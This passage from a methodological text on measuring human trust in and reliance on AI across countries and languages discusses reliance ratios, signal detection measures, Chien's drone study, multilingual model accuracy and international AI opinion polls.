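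When a scale works poorly in one country, the failure can reveal a cultural difference. Zhang and colleagues found that their scale of trust in "intermediate" people, such as ordinary friends and relatives one barely knows, was much less reliable in the United States than in China. They suggest that Chinese respondents see such people as one group, between close family and strangers, while Americans judge friends and distant relatives by separate standards. If so, a better translation would not fix the scale, because Americans have no single attitude for it to measure. The same could be true of "trust in AI" wherever people see chatbots, self-driving cars and police cameras as unrelated.

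## Comparing reliance by what people do

A researcher can record which of a system's recommendations clerks accept instead of asking whether they trust it. This avoids the need to translate words like "wary", and clerks who avoid the ends of rating scales have no middle option because they can only accept or reject each recommendation.

But acceptance depends on more than trust. If clerks in country B need a supervisor's signature to overrule the system, they will accept more recommendations than equally trusting clerks in country A, so the acceptance rate has a higher intercept in B. Language still matters, because a recommendation of "probably eligible" may sound more certain to clerks in one language than in another. Observing behaviour therefore has its own comparability problems, though an experimenter can control more of them than with a questionnaire.

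### Acceptance, switching and two ratios

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's output. It counts decisions that people would have made anyway as reliance. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision already agrees with the advice. *AI Knows Best* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, reports an "over-reliance" rate for a control group that saw no AI suggestions, so that rate can only reflect people's own mistakes.

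Many experiments therefore have people decide, see the advice, and decide again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for three measures that use both decisions. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The other two measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed, take account of who was right:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
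- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct answers kept / all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a clerk disagrees with the AI in 25 of 100 cases. The AI is right in 15 of them, and the clerk switches to its answer in 12. The clerk is right in the other ten but still switches in six. RAIR is 12/15 = 0.80, but RSR is only 4/10 = 0.40, because the clerk gives up most of the correct answers that the AI disputes. The switch fraction, 18/25 or 72 percent, combines both kinds of switching, so it can look like healthy openness to advice.

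An intervention can improve one ratio while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People seem to have become more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

The ratios also depend on skill. If clerks in A are better at the job, the cases they get wrong at first will mostly be hard ones, where they may struggle to recognise good advice. This alone could make their RAIR lower than that of clerks in B. Raees and Papangelis warn that there is still little research on whether such measures are valid across domains.

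When the AI's advice is a number instead of a choice, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the AI's answer. A clerk who estimates a payment at 400, sees the AI's estimate of 600 and settles on 550 has moved three quarters of the way, which is a weight of 0.75.

### The same acceptance rate, very different decisions

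Suppose clerks in each country judge 100 outputs and accept 70. The AI is right 80 times in country A and 60 times in country B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 66 | 45 |
| Right outputs rejected | 14 | 15 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 4 | 25 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 16 | 15 |
| **Outputs accepted** | **70** | **70** |
| **Sound decisions** | **82** | **60** |
| Under-reliance (share of right outputs rejected) | 17.5% | 25% |
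| Over-reliance (share of wrong outputs accepted) | 20% | 62.5% |

A sound decision here means accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one. The clerks in A make 82 sound decisions and the clerks in B only 60, although both groups accept 70 percent of outputs. Clerks who accepted everything would have made 80 sound decisions in A and 60 in B, so checking brought no net improvement in B, where the clerks caught 15 errors but also rejected 15 correct outputs.

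Such figures depend on the denominator. Some researchers divide the wrong outputs that people accept by all outputs, which would make over-reliance 4 percent in A and 25 percent in B. By that definition, over-reliance falls whenever the AI improves, even if people get no better at noticing its mistakes.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a clerk who accepts a wrong output because they can't tell right outputs from wrong ones and a clerk who is inclined to accept whatever appears. It assumes that the clerk forms an impression of how sound each output is and accepts those above some cutoff. It also assumes that impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two overlapping normal curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, or *d′*, as the distance between the averages of the two curves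 in standard deviations. Bias, or *c*, describes where the cutoff lies.

*d′* = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

*c* = −½ × [z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

| | z for right outputs | z for wrong outputs | Sensitivity | Bias |
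|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z(0.825) = 0.935 | z(0.20) = −0.842 | 1.78 | −0.05 |
| B | z(0.75) = 0.674 | z(0.625) = 0.319 | 0.36 | −0.50 |

A sensitivity of 0 would mean that clerks could not tell right outputs from wrong ones at all, and clerks in B are not far above 0. Their negative bias means they lean towards accepting outputs, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains in its model of advice-taking.

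The two numbers also help to separate the effect of the clerks' behavior from the effect of the AI's accuracy. If the clerks in A kept their acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs but used B's less accurate AI, they would make 0.825 × 60 + 0.80 × 40 = 81.5 sound decisions, almost as many as before. The clerks in B would make 67.5 with A's AI. This assumes that the two AIs' errors are equally easy to spot, which a researcher would have to check.

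No single bias is best everywhere. According to *Beyond AI advice*, a neutral bias works best when people and AI are similarly accurate, and accepting more helps when the AI is more accurate. Costs matter as well, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains. In the standard model, the best cutoff is

*c* = ln[(share wrong / share right) × (cost of accepting a wrong output / cost of rejecting a right one)] / *d′*

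If both mistakes do equal harm, the best bias for the clerks in A is ln(20/80) / 1.78 = −0.78. With that bias, they would accept about 85 outputs and make about 87 sound decisions, five more than they do now. They would also accept nine wrong outputs instead of four, so a reader who looked only at over-reliance would think they had got worse. If accepting a wrong output does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best bias is 0, and the clerks are already close to it. People in two countries can therefore have different biases because the same mistake does more harm in one country than in the other.

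### Drone controllers in three countries

Chien's drone experiment compared reliance by what people did in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Each of the 360 students directed five drones in two ten-minute sessions, and the drones moved twice as fast in one session as in the other. When a drone reached its destination, the student had to find an enemy target in a blurred picture and decide whether to attack.

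One of the automated aids, the target finder, drew a box around a possible target. A red border meant the target was probably there, yellow that it might be, and green that it probably was not. Red and green cues were right 80 percent of the time. Yellow cues were right 80 percent of the time for half the students and 20 percent for the rest. Students could wait three seconds for a sharper picture before deciding.

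| Target finder | USA | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| Over-reliance | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Under-reliance | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Appropriate reliance | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Approximate sensitivity | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Approximate bias | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Overall acceptance was practically identical, but Turkish students accepted more wrong suggestions and rejected more right ones. As in the invariance tests, Chien treated each student's two sessions as independent. Even if the second session added no information, which would halve the test statistics, the differences between countries would remain significant.

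The last two rows are a rough calculation from Chien's rounded figures. Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance add up to 100 percent, so they appear to be shares of all suggestions. If so, Americans accepted 66 − 12 = 54 right suggestions out of every 100 and rejected six, so about 60 were right. They accepted 90 percent of the right suggestions and 30 percent of the wrong ones, compared with about 86 and 38 percent for Turkish students. The three groups were equally inclined to accept suggestions, but the Turkish students were worse at telling which ones were right.

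One likely reason is that the Turkish students looked less carefully. Chien's checking ratio, based on how often students asked for the sharper picture, was 0.42 in Turkey, 0.48 in the United States and 0.51 in Taiwan. The groups may also have had different amounts of practice with this sort of task. Among students who steered the drones without a navigation aid, those in Turkey had a collision damage score of 22, compared with 16 in each of the other countries. Every student had the target finder, so we can't tell how well each group would have found targets without it.

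In the navigation task, the difference between countries depended on whether the path planner showed the danger its new routes avoided. When it didn't, Taiwanese students accepted an average of 11.3 of its route points, Americans 6.6 and Turkish students 4.3. When the planner highlighted the danger, the averages rose to 14.7, 13.4 and 13.0, and the countries no longer differed significantly. A researcher who tested only the version without highlighting might have concluded that Taiwanese culture encourages reliance on machines.

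### Do trust and acceptance go together more closely in some countries?

Chien correlated the students' trust in each aid with how much they accepted its suggestions. The path planner figures are for the version without highlights.

| | USA | Taiwan | Turkey | Smallest *p* for a difference between two countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target finder | .176 | .193 | .061 | .14 |
| Path planner | .274 | .171 | .442 | .11 |

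For the target finder, the correlation was significant in the United States and Taiwan but not in Turkey. Chien suggests that system reliability may matter less to the link between trust and reliance among Turks. For the path planner, however, the correlation was highest in Turkey and lowest in Taiwan, and it was significant in every country except Taiwan.

A significant correlation in one country and a non-significant one in another may still be compatible with the same true value. To compare them, an analyst applies Fisher's transformation, ½ × ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)], and divides the difference by its standard error. The published *p*-values imply 240 sessions per country for the target finder. For Taiwan and Turkey this gives

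(0.195 − 0.061) / √(1/237 + 1/237) = 1.46

which has a *p*-value of .14. The largest gap for the path planner, also between Taiwan and Turkey, has a *p*-value of .11 with 60 sessions per country. Because each student contributed two sessions, the true *p*-values are probably higher. Chien's data therefore give no good evidence that trust guides behaviour more in one of these countries than in another. To detect a difference as large as that between .193 and .061 four times out of five, a researcher would need about 870 people per country.

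All the target finder correlations are small. Across the three countries, trust accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in acceptance (0.138²). Trust also correlated negatively with over-reliance (−.140), which the denominator of the over-reliance measure helps explain. Students with the less reliable target finder trusted it less and also had more wrong suggestions to accept.

In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (2018), an article on the same experiment, Chien, Lewis and colleagues report that changing the automation's reliability and the workload had generally consistent effects in all three cultures. Comparing conditions within each country is safer than comparing levels between countries, because anything that raises acceptance equally under both conditions cancels out.

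### What else has to be equal

For a difference in reliance to say something about the people, they have to face the same task under the same conditions.

Skill and difficulty affect reliance together, since a case that is easy for an experienced clerk may be hard for a new one. In *AI Knows Best*, tutors who saw only the AI's label had an over-reliance rate of 66 percent, compared with 76 percent for people recruited on Prolific. Researchers comparing tutors in one country with online workers in another could easily report this gap as a cultural difference. They can measure skill by having everyone judge some cases without the AI.

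Incentives also affect how much people rely on AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice, most of it wrong, nearly stopped people from admitting ignorance. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people sought less advice and answered more accurately. Paying everyone the same bonus doesn't make incentives equal, because the money is a stronger incentive where wages are low. Stakes outside the experiment are harder to match. A student who bombs the wrong simulated building loses a few points, while a clerk who wrongly refuses a benefit may face an appeal.

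The share of correct outputs, or base rate, also has to match, because people who have learned that an AI is usually right have good reason to accept more of its output. The simplest solution is to show people in both countries the same prepared outputs, with the same errors, as Chien did. But if people use a live AI in their own languages, its accuracy will probably differ between languages.

### An AI that works better in English

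In 2024, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou began testing three language models on about 7,500 multiple-choice exam questions in five languages for their paper *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

| Correct answers | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 76% | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, large (70B) | 67% | 58% | 34% | 46% | 56% |
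| Llama 3.1, small (8B) | 59% | 37% | 23% | 31% | 42% |

The small Llama model scored below 25 percent in German, which is worse than guessing among four options, so it probably had trouble with the format as well as the questions. Still, two groups of clerks using the same product in English and French could be working with AIs of different quality.

Newer models still have this problem. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that reasoning models solved mathematics problems best in English, nearly as well in other languages with plenty of training text, and progressively less well in languages with little. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) found a similar drop, and found that translation helped more in languages with fewer resources.

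Matching the overall error rate would not be enough, because some errors are easier to spot than others. For *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, people and models marked 7,470 errors in 1,050 AI answers. Language errors made up a much larger share of the errors in answers written in languages such as Bengali, Indonesian and Korean than in English answers, where cultural errors made up a larger share. Readers may be more cautious about an answer with clumsy grammar than about a fluent English one that describes the wrong wedding custom.

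Readers may also have fewer sources to check in some languages. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. A third of its Twi answers cited none. Perplexity, another AI product, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in all seven languages tested, so the gap between languages can depend on the product.

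Researchers also cannot infer from a person's country which language they use with AI. *RealityTest* (2026) surveyed 784 people in five language groups, and the share who used AI in their group's language ranged from 13 to 96 percent. Most people whose main language was Hindi used AI in English. Researchers therefore have to record the language of each interaction and measure the AI's accuracy on the same cases that people judge.

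### Experiments across languages and countries

Rathi and colleagues also tested whether the same people rely on AI differently in two languages. They recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they said whether they would rely on the AI's answer or look it up.

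| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confidently worded replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's error rate when confident | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Reliance × error rate | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Japanese speakers relied on the AI's replies more in Japanese than in English for every kind of wording, including hedges. Hedges are common in Japanese, so listeners may take "I think" as politeness more than doubt. This is the behavioural equivalent of item bias, because translating the AI's reply literally changes what the same people do.

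Rathi and colleagues call the last row the risk of over-reliance. It is about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, but more than half of this difference comes from the model's higher error rate (1.32 times) and the rest from people's behaviour (1.19 times). The researchers calculated this risk rather than observing it. Participants never saw a full answer, so they could not notice a wrong one, and the error rates come from the exam questions rather than the geography quiz. The risk applies only to confident replies, whereas most of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty in Japanese were hedges.

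People's experience with an AI in one language may affect how much they rely on it in another. In *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), 32 bilingual writers used an AI assistant to write charity advertisements in English and Spanish. Those who began in English used its drafting feature 28 times for the English text. Those who began in Spanish, where the model was weaker, used it only ten times for the English text. Biswas and colleagues conclude that these writers wrongly carried their disappointment with the assistant in Spanish over to English.

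That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The writers who began in English also used the feature more in Spanish, which Biswas and colleagues count as another effect of order. Both results would also appear if the 16 writers in that group happened to like the assistant more.

Writing experiments also show that the fit between an AI and its users affects reliance. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited drafts written in an indirect style, closer to Japanese custom, and a direct style, closer to American custom. The scores measure how much of the draft they kept.

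| Draft | Japanese participants | American participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0.904 | 0.937 | 0.033 |
| Direct | 0.869 | 0.945 | 0.076 |

Americans kept more of both drafts than the Japanese did, but the gap was more than twice as large with the direct draft. A product that writes in a direct, American style would make Japanese users look especially reluctant to rely on AI.

People who accept more suggestions are not necessarily more satisfied with them, either. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared 36 Indians and 29 Americans who wrote short texts in English with automatic suggestions. Indians accepted 25 percent of the suggestions and Americans 19 percent, and the AI wrote 53 percent of the Indians' final text and 42 percent of the Americans'. But Indians also changed suggestions in more of their tasks. The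 suggestions had a Western slant, such as Christmas for a favourite festival. Indians may have accepted more suggestions because they found typing in English slower, and then had to correct them.

None of these writing tasks has a right answer, so they can't reveal over-reliance. Of the experiments described here, only Chien's recorded what people in different countries did with right and wrong outputs.

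### Asking people how much they rely

Questionnaires can also ask about reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) includes the question "How much did the AI influence your decisions?" The answers are self-reported, and people may not know how much they were influenced. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated .425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation. The ratings explained about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour, which is far more than trust explained in Chien's experiment but not enough to replace observation.

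Self-reports are especially poor at revealing over-reliance, because a clerk who accepts a wrong recommendation doesn't know it is wrong. In the experiments on saying "I don't know", people with access to AI advice gave more wrong answers and felt more confident than people without it.

Questions about trust in general are even less closely related to behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI. It proposes asking people about their trust after each decision and comparing the answer with what they do next. This is a better test because the answer and the behaviour concern the same system.

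### How many errors a clerk has to see

Behavioural scores look objective, but a score for one person can be very noisy. Suppose that clerks accept 30 percent of wrong outputs on average, and that their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each clerk sees *n* wrong outputs, the reliability of the over-reliance score (the share of its variance that reflects real differences between clerks) is

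0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20 / *n*)

where 0.01 is the variance of the true rates and 0.20 / *n* is the variance due to chance.

| Wrong outputs per clerk | Reliability | Observed correlation with trust if the true one is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Each clerk would have to judge 800 outputs to reach a reliability of 0.80 with an AI that is right nine times in ten. The table also shows how a false difference between countries can arise. If the AI makes 20 errors in country A and 40 in country B, trust will seem to predict over-reliance better in B even if the true relation is the same in both. National averages are affected much less. With 100 clerks who each see ten wrong outputs, the average has a standard error of only 1.7 percentage points.

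Sensitivity scores also have a problem when each person judges only a few outputs. If a clerk rejects all five wrong outputs, the share accepted is zero and *d′* is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people recognise AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. The clerk's share becomes 0.5/6, or 8 percent, which is usable but depends heavily on the correction.

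Chien's results chapters don't report how consistent students' reliance was from one session to the next, so we can't tell how much noise lowered the correlations with trust. Researchers can estimate this by scoring odd- and even-numbered cases separately in each country and correlating the two scores.

### Using each measure to check the other

The most useful design varies the AI's accuracy and measures both trust and reliance in every country. Suppose some clerks in countries A and B use an AI that is right 60 percent of the time and others use one that is right 80 percent. If the better AI raises acceptance by the same amount in both countries but raises trust scores by 1.0 point in A and 0.5 in B, the trust scale may have lower loadings in B. Interviews could then show whether respondents there find its wording vague.

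A constant gap is harder to interpret. Chien's Turkish students rated the target finder lower than the others did but accepted just as many of its suggestions. They may have been more reluctant to give high ratings, or they may have trusted it less and followed it anyway because they had little time. A balanced scale or anchoring vignettes would help test the first explanation, and a session without time pressure would test the second.

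The same change can also affect the two kinds of measure differently. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages. Some versions of the chatbot were more humanlike, with a name, emojis and a warmer manner. Participants then rated their trust and played a game for real rewards, in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot.

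Across the six countries, people entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions of the chatbot. In Brazil, humanlike design raised self-reported trust, while in Japan one humanlike version lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly call these national results exploratory, because about 100 people tried each version in each country. The game measures willingness to take a risk on a chatbot, not the ability to catch its mistakes. To measure that ability, researchers would have to give the same participants advice that is sometimes wrong and record which advice they accept.

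## What country comparisons can say about trust and human oversight

In September 2026, three polling organisations published comparisons of how people in dozens of countries see AI. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Pew Research Center, an American institute, interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes results from Gallup and Microsoft for the first 37 of a planned 140 countries. Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries whether they find AI chatbots trustworthy. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Melbourne Business School) summarises a slightly older study of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne.

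| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | Whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited, more concerned or equally both | In the median country, 37% more concerned and 41% equally both |
| Gallup | Whether they feel happy, worried and so on about AI; whether they trust it "to provide accurate information" | Positive feelings more common in 34 of 37 countries |
| Ipsos | Whether AI chatbots are trustworthy | 23% trustworthy, 40% untrustworthy |
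| KPMG and Melbourne | Whether they trust AI systems | 39% in advanced economies, 57% in emerging ones |

Pew's question in the table is about feelings. Ipsos asked about trustworthiness, and Gallup asked only about trust in accuracy. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that trust in AI can also involve safety, fairness and privacy. A country could therefore rank high in one poll and low in another without the polls contradicting each other.

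Analysts can't run an invariance test on Gallup's trust question or the Ipsos chatbot question, because each is a single item. They could test Gallup's questions about emotions, since there are several, and the Melbourne study, which used more than one question about trust. However, the school's summary of the Melbourne study gives only percentages.

### Two polls with opposite headlines

Pew's figures suggest that people around the world are worried about AI, while Gallup's, published within a week of Pew's, suggest that they are hopeful. The two sets of 37 countries differ, since Pew's includes France and Diego-Rosell had not yet seen French results, but differences in question wording alone could produce the contradiction.

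In the English wording, published with its results for the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) asks how people feel, overall, about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". Respondents choose "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". Gallup tried a similar choice between "hopeful" and "worried" but dropped it after people objected to choosing (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). One woman in India called herself 70 percent hopeful and 30 percent worried. Gallup now asks a separate yes/no question about each feeling.

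Imagine 100 people who answer both polls:

| Feelings about AI | People | Answer to Pew | Positive feelings for Gallup | Negative feelings for Gallup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only positive | 20 | More excited | Yes | No |
| Mixed, evenly | 40 | Equally both | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed, mostly concern | 30 | More concerned | Yes | Yes |
| Only negative | 10 | More concerned | No | Yes |

Pew would count 40 of these people as concerned and 20 as excited, while Gallup would count 90 with positive feelings and 80 with negative ones. Both counts would be accurate, but a minister who read only one would have a poor idea of what these people feel.

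The polls also differ in who answers. Gallup asks its attitude questions only of people who have heard of AI, so Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 25 countries most adults who are aware of AI expect it to improve their daily lives. Suppose 60 percent of aware adults expect this in each of two countries, but 95 percent of adults are aware of AI in the first and 50 percent in the second. Aware adults who expect an improvement then make up 57 percent of all adults in the first country and 30 percent in the second.

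Pew Research Center's spring 2026 international survey, which probably included the AI questions, combined telephone, face-to-face and online interviews, according to its *Methodology* (2026). If interviewers visited people at home in poorer countries and telephoned them in richer ones, some of the difference in their answers may come from the interview method.

### Why a single question can't be tested

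An invariance test needs more observed numbers than unknowns. One rating question gives an average and a variance in each country, so an analyst comparing two countries has four numbers. Even a model that assumes the question works identically in both has five unknowns: a shared loading, intercept and error variance, plus the average and variance of trust in country B (with those in A set to 0 and 1). Four numbers are therefore too few to test whether the question works the same way in both countries.

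A yes/no question gives even less information, only one percentage per country. Suppose 50 percent of people in A and 40 percent in B say they trust AI. If trust follows a normal curve, average trust may be 0.25 standard deviations lower in B, or it may be equal and people in B may need 0.25 standard deviations more trust before they say yes. A larger sample would make both percentages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

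By the same arithmetic, the Melbourne study's shares of 39 percent in advanced economies and 57 percent in emerging ones are 0.46 standard deviations apart on a normal curve. Differences in translation and answering habits would have to add up to almost half a standard deviation to explain the whole gap. That would be a large but not implausible bias, and one half that size would still account for half the gap.

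### Evidence that can stand in for a test

A pollster can instead test how people understand the questions before running the survey, as Gallup did. In November and December 2025, local interviewers went through the draft questions with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Most took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI confused people, so Gallup replaced it with common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and named tools familiar in each country.

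Local examples make the question easier to understand, but they can also change what people judge. If the tools that Gallup names in one country work better than those it names in another, trust may differ for that reason alone. Gallup also interviewed people in only four of more than 140 countries. With an average of 12 people per country, interviewers would miss a misreading shared by a tenth of the population about 28 percent of the time. Lau and Nugroho treat comparability as an open question and will keep checking it as the answers come in.

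A pollster can also test the effect of wording with an experiment. Suppose translators can't agree on the best word for "concerned". The pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen people the question with one defensible word, and another 1,000 with a second. If 35 percent say they are more concerned with one word and 45 percent with the other, the wording changes the result by about ten points, with a margin of error of roughly four. An eight-point gap between this country and its neighbour would then be weak evidence of a real difference in concern. The experiment adds little to the survey's cost because the pollster needs those 2,000 interviews anyway.

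Comparisons within a country are safer still, because the same people use the same words and answer scale. In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 percent told Pew that they trust China to regulate AI, compared with 35 percent for the United States and 34 percent for the European Union. A general reluctance to say "trust" would lower all three figures, so it probably doesn't explain China's lead. The question is about governments, however, so the answers are only weak evidence of trust in AI itself.

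Ipsos has the data for a similar comparison, since it asked about chatbots alongside doctors, politicians and other groups. In nine countries, all English-speaking or European, a majority find chatbots untrustworthy. To see whether those countries distrust chatbots or distrust nearly everyone, an analyst could use the Ipsos country index, which subtracts "untrustworthy" ratings from "trustworthy" ones across professions. Here is how that might look for two imaginary countries:

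| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots: trustworthy minus untrustworthy | −30 | −10 |
| The same, averaged across professions | −20 | +5 |
| Chatbots relative to professions | −10 | −15 |

People in country A rate chatbots lower than people in country B do, but they also rate everyone else lower. Compared with the other ratings in each country, chatbots do worse in B. Subtracting those other ratings removes differences in answering habits along with any real difference in general trust, so the result measures only how people rate chatbots relative to everyone else.

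Questions with opposite meanings offer another check. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, charts how many people in more than 30 countries agree with eight statements about AI. Japan is consistently among the countries with the lowest agreement, whether the statement is about excitement or nervousness. People who simply dislike AI should agree more often that it makes them nervous, so low agreement with both suggests either indifference to AI or a general reluctance to agree with survey statements.

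A harder problem is that people's general mood can affect their answers about everything. Besides the United States, Gallup found more negative than positive feelings about AI only in Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell suggests that people who already live with worry and stress may react to AI in the same way, and says the data can't separate general worry from worry about AI. Gallup has long asked people in its wider World Poll whether they felt worried the previous day, so analysts could at least check whether worry about AI exceeds what general worry would predict.

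### A ranking assembled from unrelated studies

The polls at least used much the same question for everyone. The supplement to a review of research on trust in AI makes a much weaker comparison, ranking 36 countries by "initial trust" on a scale from 0 to 100. Malaysia comes first with 79.8, followed by Norway, Lesotho and Iraq. According to another table in the supplement, the review found only two studies each for Norway, Lesotho and Iraq, and one each for Lebanon and Slovenia. The scores may still be based on hundreds of people, but one unusual sample could put a country near the top.

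The studies also covered different settings. Among those the review sorts by setting, 14 Indian studies concern shopping and three concern healthcare, compared with five on shopping and 24 on healthcare in the United States. India's higher score in the ranking (69.5, against 61.5 for the United States) may therefore partly reflect the difference between trusting a shopping assistant and trusting a medical system.

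The conversion to a common scale also seems to favour some countries. Norway's exact score, 79.5714, is 5.57/7 as a percentage, and Slovenia's, 55.4286, is 3.88/7. The reviewers appear to have divided each average by the highest possible answer, which would give a neutral answer 60 on a five-point scale (3/5) but 57 on a seven-point scale (4/7). A difference of that size is worth six or seven places in the middle of the ranking. Subtracting the lowest possible answer from both the average and the highest answer before dividing would have avoided this, because a neutral answer would always score 50.

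### How a biased average leads to the wrong training

A misleading ranking does limited harm unless someone acts on it. Suppose the benefits offices in countries A and B share a training programme that flags any clerk who scores above 3.5 out of 5 as trusting the system too much. Clerks in the two countries trust the system equally, but the translator chose a milder word for "trust" in A, so clerks there average 3.7 and clerks in B average 3.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.8.

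- In A the cut-off is (3.5 − 3.7) / 0.8 = −0.25 standard deviations from the average, and about 60 percent of clerks score above it.
- In B it is (3.5 − 3.3) / 0.8 = +0.25 standard deviations from the average, and about 40 percent score above it.

If each country has 1,000 clerks, the programme sends 600 from A and 400 from B on a course about the dangers of trusting machines. An official who sees those numbers will probably conclude that clerks in A trust machines too much.

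In this example, all the clerks accepted 90 percent of right outputs and 30 percent of wrong ones before the course, and the system is right 80 percent of the time. The course makes them more suspicious of every output but no better at finding errors. In signal detection terms, it raises their cutoff for accepting an output by 0.4 standard deviations and leaves their sensitivity unchanged.

| Per 100 outputs | Before the course | After the course |
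|---|---|---|
| Right outputs rejected | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 | 4 |
| Sound decisions | 86 | 81 |

More clerks took the course in A than in B, so the average number of sound decisions falls to about 83 in A and 84 in B. The two groups began with equal trust and skill, but a translation error has made the clerks in A slightly worse at oversight.

The course is worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But that would be true for clerks in both countries, so the programme would have left out 600 people in B who needed the course as much as their colleagues in A.

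Setting each country's cut-off at its own average would flag half the clerks in both countries. That happens to be fair here, but the result would be the same if clerks in A really were far more trusting. A defensible cut-off has to be based on behaviour, such as the score above which clerks in that country start to accept noticeably more wrong outputs. If no such score exists, the questionnaire can't help choose whom to train.

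### Why even an invariant trust score can't show calibration

Suppose the ministries fix the translation, the scale passes every test of invariance, and clerks in both countries now average 3.5 out of 5. Readers can then conclude that the two groups trust the system equally. Whether they trust it too much depends on how good the system is, and a score of 3.5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

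The ministries could ask a different question: "Out of 100 recommendations, how many do you think are right?"

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Recommendations that clerks think are right | 80 | 80 |
| Recommendations that are right | 95 | 60 |
| Error in the clerks' estimate | 15 too low | 20 too high |

Clerks in A underestimate their system and clerks in B overestimate theirs, although the two groups have identical attitudes. Answers in percentages also avoid some translation problems, since "80 out of 100" means the same in every language. People may still favour round numbers or have trouble with proportions, so this question needs interviews too.

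Even an accurate estimate would not show whether clerks can recognise wrong recommendations. To learn that, researchers have to compare the clerks' decisions with the correct answers.

Polls are weaker evidence about human oversight than workplace questionnaires are. Gallup found that daily users of AI tend to trust its information more, but Diego-Rosell says it is unknown whether use builds trust or trust leads to use. Even if experience does build trust, the extra trust could be justified by good results, or it could exist because users never noticed the AI's errors.

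### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI, like the system in the benefits office, that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

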